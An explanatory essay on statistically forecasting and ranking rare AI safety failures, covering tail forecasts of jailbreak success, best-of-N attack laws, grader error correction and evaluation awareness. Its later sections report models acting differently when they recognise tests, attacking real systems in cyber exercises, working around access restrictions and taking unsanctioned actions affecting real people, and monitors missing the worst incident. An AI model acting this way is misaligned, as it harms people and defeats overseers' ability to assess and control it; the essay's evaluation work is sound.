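In the first version of the paper, the last formula has ln n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form. With a = −10 and b = −30, the correct formula gives the worst of a million queries a probability of 0.0064, while the printed one gives 0.99. Forecasts made with the printed sign would have been useless, so it is probably only a misprint.

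Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−ln(worst-query probability) = C n^(−c), where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

### A ranking that depends on scale

If the right-hand side is 20 n^(−0.1) for one model and 40 n^(−0.2) for another, the second model starts out safer, but the danger of its worst query increases faster as the deployment grows.

| Queries | Worst query, first model | Worst query, second model | Worse model |
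|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000033 | 0.00000012 | first, by a factor of 27 |
| 1,024 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | equal |
| 10,000 | 0.00035 | 0.0018 | second, by a factor of 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0066 | 0.080 | second, by a factor of 12 |

The two are equal when n^0.1 = 2, or n = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. A developer who compares the highest elicitation probabilities from 100 test queries will usually judge the first model worse, although the second is much worse at a million queries.

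The models' ranking by behaviour frequency also reverses, in this case as the threshold changes. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, 0.4% of queries are dangerous for the first model and 0.2% for the second. With a threshold of one half, the second model has far more dangerous queries, one in 640 million compared with one in 400 trillion for the first.

If the two power laws hold for all queries, the mean elicitation probabilities are 3.5 in ten million for the first model and 12 in ten million for the second, so the second is worse on average at every scale, even at 100 queries. But averaging the elicitation probabilities in a test of 1,000 queries will often rank the models in the wrong order. This is because queries rarer than one in 1,000 account for 97% of the second model's failure probability and only 54% of the first's, while the more common queries contribute about five times as much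 to the first model's mean as to the second's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of the 19 substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which is the same as assuming that −ln p is log-normal.

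The straight-line forecast was off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline was too low in 72%. The advantage depends on having enough test queries. With 100 queries and a deployment of 10,000, the two methods were about equally accurate, with average errors of 2.15 for the forecast and 2.10 for the baseline. With 1,000 queries and a deployment of 90,000, the errors were 1.2 for the forecast and 2.5 for the baseline.

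Jones and colleagues also report that the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure covers all the settings, the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average for the overall average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude. Errors that large matter more for a ranking than the typical error, because a single one can move a model from first place to last.

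Forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by about 0.8 powers of ten on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. They covered only cases where fewer than one query in the evaluation set would be expected to exceed the threshold. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without the fixed target answers. They sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced a failure, and counted the answers that contained the key word. The forecast of the worst query had an error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when the highest probability in the evaluation set was used as the forecast. The errors were smaller partly because the task was easier. Deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the highest probabilities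 were large enough to measure by sampling.

The method also worked for behaviour that no user is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with two options about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option under a given system prompt. For single questions, the method's average error was 0.06 powers of ten, half that of the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the evaluation set has pushed the probability above one half, and in those cases the method's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that multiple-choice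 answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

### Dividing a budget between two red-teaming models

One experiment used the forecasts to choose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for generating a red team's attack queries. A red team searches for a model's failures before release. In the experiment, each Sonnet query costs 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. The team wants the single most effective query its budget can buy, so it might compare the most effective of 50,000 Haiku queries with the most effective of 5,000 Sonnet queries. This is a ranking-and-selection problem with two systems, except that the right choice depends on how many times the selected system will then be run.

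Based on 100 to 1,000 queries of each kind, the forecasts picked the better generator in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the generator that wins more often would have been right in 54%. When the true worst-query probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right in 79% of settings. These results are modest for a choice between two systems. Jones and colleagues note that the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. The budget allows more Haiku queries than Sonnet queries, so the Haiku forecasts extrapolate further and the bias favours Haiku.

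In their other experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the error of each forecast, not how often the forecasts ranked two models correctly.

### Tests on newer models

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to eleven newer models: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and five Gemma 3 models with 0.27 to 27 billion. The queries were real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chats, and a failure was an answer that began with an offensive word. Forecasts made from 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability of failure on the worst query was typically 8 to 46 times the forecast for Qwen3 and 5 to 246 times for Gemma 3.

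These factors vary widely between models and show no trend with model size, so two models with the same forecast could have very different risks. The figures do not show how different, because the worst deployment size varies from model to model, and 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues used.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts. The first is noise from fitting a line to ten scores. The second is an upward bias, which arises because the highest score in a test is sometimes much rarer than its assumed position implies. With 44 test queries, 891 deployment queries and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast corresponds to the worst of about 2,400 queries. Assuming different positions for the ten scores, or reading the line at about 420 queries instead of 891, would remove this bias but not the noise.

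Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too low if high scores become rarer more slowly than the line assumes, and too high if they become rarer faster. The direction of the error can change with the size of the test. On a related score for toxic and flagged prompts, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and clearly too high from 25,000.

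The test may also lack a type of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works unusually well on one model. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 90,000 will almost certainly contain several. The ten highest scores then come only from other queries, and the fit doesn't show that any are missing. A mismatch between test and deployment queries has the same effect. In a game where users try to extract a secret password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment queries from the other types. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

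Their remedy is to retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. But retraining changes the models, so a developer choosing among finished ones would have to retrain every candidate in the same way and test it again.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result with elicitation probabilities of real harmful answers. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

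1 − F(τ)^n.

With F estimated from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, the formula closely matched the results for the other 70%. This test was much easier than predicting a real deployment, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, with 25 rewordings of each request, both groups must have contained rewordings of nearly every request.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes three ways to find a difference in tail shape that does not exist: using too few extreme values, using scores with an upper limit, and trying several thresholds until one gives the desired result. Each would have produced a publishable false positive in a standard set-up. The paper proposes fixing the analysis in advance and gives a formula for how many extreme values are needed to detect a given difference. The choice of ten scores is also a threshold,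 so a developer should fix it before seeing the results.

### Repeated attempts at the same queries

Risk also grows when users repeat the same query. The usual measure is the attack success rate at N, the share of harmful queries that succeed at least once in N attempts. For a query with elicitation probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. The average of this chance over many queries falls more slowly, because queries with low p are likely to keep failing for many more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, both for attacks and for mathematical problems.

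This law describes success after many attempts, which depends on how many queries have elicitation probabilities close to zero. The forecast for the worst of n queries depends instead on the highest probabilities, so a model can rank well on one measure and badly on the other.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a rival law by assuming that the elicitation probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the share of queries that still have no success is then proportional to N^(−α). If a test with n attempts per query gives a success rate A_n, the forecast is

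A_N ≈ 1 − (1 − A_n)(n/N)^α.

For example, suppose that after 100 attempts per query, one model has failed on 60% of queries and has an α of 0.2, while another has failed on 50% and has an α of 0.5. A larger α means the share of failed queries rises faster, so the second model's forecast overtakes the first's at about 210 attempts. By 10,000 attempts, the forecast is 84% for the first model and 95% for the second. One passage in the paper reverses the effect of α, but the formula is clear.

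Based on 100 attempts at each of 159 queries, the forecast for 1,000 attempts had an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The baseline, which uses each query's observed success rate as its true probability, had an error of 12.0 points, mainly because it assigns zero probability to any query with no observed successes. Feng and colleagues also observed a reversal between two attack methods used on GPT-4.1-mini, in which the method with the lower success rate on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

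*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why fitting a straight line to such curves can mislead. The points on the curve come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A power law may also appear only after many attempts. If the share of unsolved queries is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly, a short test mostly measures the first term, although the second determines the long-run result. The paper also fits a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law itself. Growth appears to speed up at large N, which that paper attributes to the finite size of the datasets.

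Kazdan and colleagues save samples by giving the next attempt to the hardest query that has had the fewest attempts. In a simplified model, they show that attempts are most useful on queries with a success probability near 1/(2N) when forecasting N attempts, or 1 in 2,000 for 1,000 attempts. The worst-query forecast needs the opposite allocation because it uses only the highest scores. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that testers stop sampling from queries that are unlikely to have one of those scores.

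*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) both report that the ranking of models changes when testers sample more answers to the same prompts. Both papers rank models by average failure probability, whose true value does not depend on the number of samples, so these changes reflect better estimates. A change in ranking by the share of queries that succeed at least once, however, reflects a real change in risk.

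### Selecting a model from the forecasts

No published procedure uses these forecasts to select a model with a guaranteed error probability, but a developer can combine the parts:

1. Choose the measure and the deployment size n first. If the measure is aggregate risk, the target is the mean elicitation probability, and the forecast supplies only the contribution of queries too rare for the test.
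2. Draw one random set of queries from the expected deployment and give it to every model.
3. Sample a few answers to each query, then many more to those that could be among the model's highest scores. Use only fresh answers for the final estimates, because the queries that looked worst in the first round were partly unlucky.
4. Fit the line to the k highest scores of each model and calculate its forecast for n queries.
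5. Repeat the analysis on resampled data, and record how often each model comes out worst and how often each pair changes order.
6. If several models come out worst in a substantial share of the repetitions, test more queries and start again from step 3, or report all of them as possible worst systems.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports ranking reversals in a similar way, for six models and 1,000 resamples. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places, while pairs in the middle of the ranking swapped more often.

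Ordinary resampling should use the same draw of queries for every model, which makes the comparison more precise if the same queries are dangerous for all of them. But resampling handles extremes badly, because the highest-scoring query is missing from 37% of resamples and other queries appear several times, creating ties among the ten highest scores. An alternative is to simulate new scores from each fitted line, take the ten highest, and fit the line again.

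If the fitted lines happened to match the two power laws in the earlier example, simulation with separate queries for each model would give approximately these results:

| Test queries per model | Scores in the fit | Deployment | Repetitions in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | fewer than 1 in 100 |

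At a million queries the second model is twelve times worse, but a test of 1,000 queries would miss this one time in six. Testing 10,000 queries helps only a little if the fit still uses ten scores, because most of the noise comes from estimating the slope from so few points. Using the top 100 scores removes most of that noise, but the tail then has to be straight from the worst 1% of queries onwards. Repeating the fit with a different number of scores (k) is a simple check. If the order of the models changes, curvature in the tail may be the cause.

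The forecasts in this example would also be too high. By Schwarzer and Niekum's formula, a fit to ten of 1,000 scores would on average give scores that correspond to 0.023 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, instead of 0.0066 and 0.080. The bias doesn't change the models' order here, but a developer should correct it before comparing a forecast with a fixed safety limit.

The noise in a forecast is proportional to c, the speed at which the worst query becomes more dangerous. If each model has its own queries and the number of scores in the fit grows with the number of queries, the best split gives each model a share of the queries roughly proportional to its c. The second model would then get twice as many queries as the first.

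Resampling cannot detect a type of query that is missing from the test, because every repetition uses the same queries or a line fitted to them. A developer can look for missing types by holding back part of the data, for instance by using 1,000 of the 10,000 queries to forecast the worst of the other 9,000 for each model. If the forecast for one model is far too low, that model's place in the ranking is unreliable. This check covers only types of query common enough to appear among the 10,000.

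## How grading errors and test conditions can reverse the ranking

A grader can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless output, or miss a real failure by passing it. When failures are rare, nearly every output is harmless, so even a grader that rarely flags a harmless output may flag more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Comparing flag counts can then rank systems by how often they trigger false alarms.

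Configurations A and B from the running example fail in 2 and 1 of 10,000 runs. Suppose the grader catches every failure but also flags 1.0 in 1,000 harmless outputs of A and 1.5 in 1,000 of B:

| Per 10,000 runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 15 |
| All flags | 12 | 16 |

The observed rates are 1.2 in 1,000 for A and 1.6 in 1,000 for B, so B looks worse although A fails twice as often. More runs make this wrong ranking more likely, and after about 47,000 runs of each configuration, B would have more flags than A in 95% of tests.

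Let s be the detection rate, the share of real failures that the grader flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A system with failure probability p then has a flag rate of

r = sp + f(1 − p) ≈ sp + f.

False alarms add to the failure probability, while misses multiply it by s, the share of failures the grader detects. With perfect detection, the flag rates rank A and B correctly unless B's false-alarm rate exceeds A's by at least 1 in 10,000. For C and D, which fail in 10 and 1 of a million runs, the threshold is 9 in a million. Misses do less damage, since they reverse A and B only if the grader detects A's failures at less than half the rate it detects B's. To reverse C and D, it would have to detect C's failures at less than a tenth the rate it detects D's.

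If the false-alarm rate is the same for both systems, their flag rates are still in the right order, but the difference is harder to detect. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for both A and B, a 95% chance of ranking them correctly needs about 620,000 runs of each, compared with 81,000 with a perfect grader.

### Measured error rates of model graders

Researchers who use a language model as the grader often check a sample of its verdicts against human labels. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checked 500 outputs this way, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked 270. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks and checked 855 outputs in each condition.

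| Graded outputs | Harmless outputs flagged | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 10 of 74 (14%) | about 26 of 196 (13%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |

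The second row differs from the published rates, which are 3.7% for false alarms and 9.6% for misses. Those rates are the errors as a share of all 270 outputs, rather than false alarms as a share of harmless outputs and misses as a share of harmful ones.

The memory experiment shows how much the false-alarm rate can differ between two configurations with the same grader. The flags still ranked the configurations correctly because real failures were common, at 10% of outputs without memory and 21% with it. If neither configuration had produced any failures, the same false-alarm rates would have made the agent with memory look almost four times as dangerous.

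Answer style is one reason for such differences. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were answers that began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. A model that explains its refusals will therefore trigger more false alarms than one that refuses in a single sentence.

Graders also differ in the errors they make. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the model graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was as high as twenty to one, and it fell to about five to one when the prompt included a few worked examples. Another grader raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated safety graders on 35,508 answers to Chinese-language queries and found that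 none was best on every measure. A developer should therefore use the same grader and grading prompt for every system, although the memory experiment shows that this does not make the error rates equal.

These samples contain many harmful and borderline outputs, and false alarms are probably much rarer among everyday outputs. But comparing A with B requires knowing the difference between the grader's false-alarm rates on the two systems to within 1 in 10,000. Even if a grader raised no false alarms on 772 harmless outputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

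### Correcting the flag rates

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

For A this is (0.0012 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or 2 in 10,000, and for B it is 1 in 10,000, so the correction restores the right order. The developer has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as

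[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of graded runs, m₀ the number of harmless outputs with human labels and m₁ the number of real failures with human labels.

When failures are rare, the middle term dominates. Suppose the developer grades a million runs of each configuration and has people label 10,000 harmless outputs of each. The standard error is 3.2 in 10,000 for A and 3.9 in 10,000 for B, which is larger than the failure probabilities. The corrected estimates have only a 58% chance of being in the right order. People would find about ten false alarms on average among A's labelled outputs, but in 30% of attempts they would find twelve or more, which would make A's corrected failure probability zero or negative.

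More runs hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rates. Ranking A and B correctly with 95% probability takes about 680,000 human labels per configuration. If people graded every output and no model grader were used, 81,000 would be enough. In general, the correction saves human work only if false alarms are rarer than real failures, or slightly more common. It suits ordinary accuracy scores much better. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human labels for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but 10 points is a thousand times the gap between A and B.

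Measuring s and f on one model and reusing them for the others cannot correct a wrong ranking, because the formula then gives a higher estimate to whichever system has more flags. With A's error rates, the corrected estimate for B would be 6 in 10,000, three times that for A.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows grading errors reversing a ranking on real data. Two language models graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. A grader's quality, J = s − f, is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it guesses. One grader had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, correcting the scores with shared error rates gave worse results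 than leaving them uncorrected.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking that the difference is close to zero, but warns that a small difference does not by itself justify assuming shared error rates. This warning matters a great deal when failures are rare. In the example with A and B, the J values are both excellent, at 0.999 and 0.9985, but the ranking is still wrong.

A method called PPI++ performed better in the simulations. It starts from the failure rate in each model's human-labelled sample and uses the grader's verdicts only to reduce the noise. For A and B, it would need about 70,000 human labels per configuration instead of 81,000. The saving is small because so few of the outputs the grader flags are real failures.

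*Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a single model's failure rate exceeds a set limit, allowing for the grader's errors. Its experiments used limits from 1% to 99%, so even the lowest was fifty times A's failure probability.

### Human review and random checks

Having people review every flagged output is usually much cheaper. In 81,000 runs of each configuration, the grader would flag about 97 outputs of A and 130 of B. Checking these 227 outputs removes the false alarms and leaves about 16 real failures of A and 8 of B.

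The reviewers can make a few mistakes without changing the ranking. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, A's measured failure rate rises by only 0.1 per 10,000 runs and B's by 0.15. If they wrongly confirm 20%, A and B appear to tie at 4 failures per 10,000 runs. Errors of this size are possible when the definition of a failure is vague. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers, chosen partly because automatic graders disagreed about them. After the raters settled their disagreements, 108 answers still counted as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times.

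Reviewing the grader's flags does not reveal the failures it missed. If the grader detects 40% of A's failures and 90% of B's, the confirmed rates are 0.8 and 0.9 in 10,000, and B looks slightly worse even though A fails twice as often. Detection can be poorest for the model with the most serious failures. Anthropic tested new offline monitors on past incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The monitors caught all but the incident Anthropic considered most concerning, which involved Claude Mythos 5.

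People can find failures the grader missed by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs, but they have to read more as failures become rarer. If the grader misses half of A's failures, they have to read 10,000 unflagged outputs on average to find one. If it misses half of D's, they have to read two million. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged outputs are failures, they have to read about 30,000 and find no failures.

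An easier way to measure the detection rate is to mix known failures into the outputs and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 90 of 100, the detection rate is known to within about 6 percentage points, however rare real failures are. That is precise enough for most rankings, because misses change the order only when detection rates differ between systems by a large factor. However, failures written for this purpose may be easier to spot than natural ones. Unless they at least imitate each system's style, the check will not show whether the grader misses one system's failures more often than another's.

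### Systems that behave differently under test

Even a perfect grader sees only what a system does in the test. Suppose a system treats the situation as a test in a share e of its runs, and fails k times as often in those runs as it otherwise would. If it fails with probability p in deployment, its failure probability in the test is

p × (1 − e + ek).

If the factor in brackets is the same for every system, the test ranks the systems correctly even though the failure probabilities it gives are wrong. The comparison still needs more runs, because fewer failures occur. The test reverses the order of A and B only if A's factor is less than half of B's. This happens, for example, if neither configuration ever fails when it recognises a test, and A recognises 90% of tests while B recognises 30%. A then fails an average of 0.2 times per 10,000 test runs, and B 0.7 times.

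Measured differences between recent models are much smaller. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

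In the extreme case where the models never fail in those transcripts, the factor is 0.57 for Mythos 5.2 and 0.68 for Opus 5. This difference could reverse the order only if Mythos 5.2 were worse in deployment by less than about 20%, so it would not reverse a gap like the one between A and B. But the calculation assumes that recognition is equally common in all scenarios. If one model recognises nearly every scenario in which it might cause a catastrophe, its average recognition rate over all transcripts is a poor guide to how many catastrophes the test suppresses.

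The figures also don't give k, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Measuring k takes many runs when failures are rare. Finding out whether recognition halves A's failure rate takes about 81,000 runs in each condition, because it is the same task as telling A from B.

A model that recognises a test can also take harmful actions more often, because it may be more willing to attack a system it believes is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Their rates in a real environment might therefore be lower, in which case the test ranks the models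 correctly but understates the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models.

Models can also respond differently to the same change in conditions. When the researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model's behaviour changed little, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Two models that look equally dangerous under vague instructions may therefore differ greatly under clear ones. A developer can vary the conditions in the same way for every system and check whether the ranking changes.

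Some failures can occur only under particular conditions. The UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An exercise without internet access would have recorded no such actions for any model. Safeguards can also change the ranking, so a developer choosing what to release needs to compare models together with their safeguards. If the safeguards stop 90% of A's failures and half of B's, B can become the more dangerous configuration.

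### When an assessment might miss a dangerous model

Outside reviewers have raised the same concern about whole safety assessments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR based its confidence in the model partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. An unreleased model has no such record, so this evidence cannot be used to compare it with a released one.

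Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of the report.

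An assessment that might not detect a higher risk is a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose it clears 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. Clearing a model then raises the odds that it is safe by a factor of only about 1.6, and two cleared models remain tied even if one is dangerous. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also weakens as models become more capable, so a developer cannot reuse it for a more capable successor.

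### Failures found after the event

Companies find some rare failures only by searching their records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions. Some cases involved US government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

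The number of cases found for a model depends on how often it fails, how much people used it and how likely the search is to find a failure. If a search finds 3 cases in 50,000 sessions of one model and 6 in a million sessions of another, the second model has more cases but a rate ten times lower, assuming the search works equally well for both. The Haiku case therefore shows what that model can do, but not that it is more dangerous than the others.

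Gaps in a search for incidents can make one model look safer than it is. Anthropic's first review missed the transcripts containing the fourth cybersecurity incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Until Anthropic found those transcripts, it had attributed no incident to that model.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search is thorough, because a method that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four incidents were also similar, all occurring in exercises built by the same outside partner, so a model that fails in some other way could still have a clean record after such a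 search.
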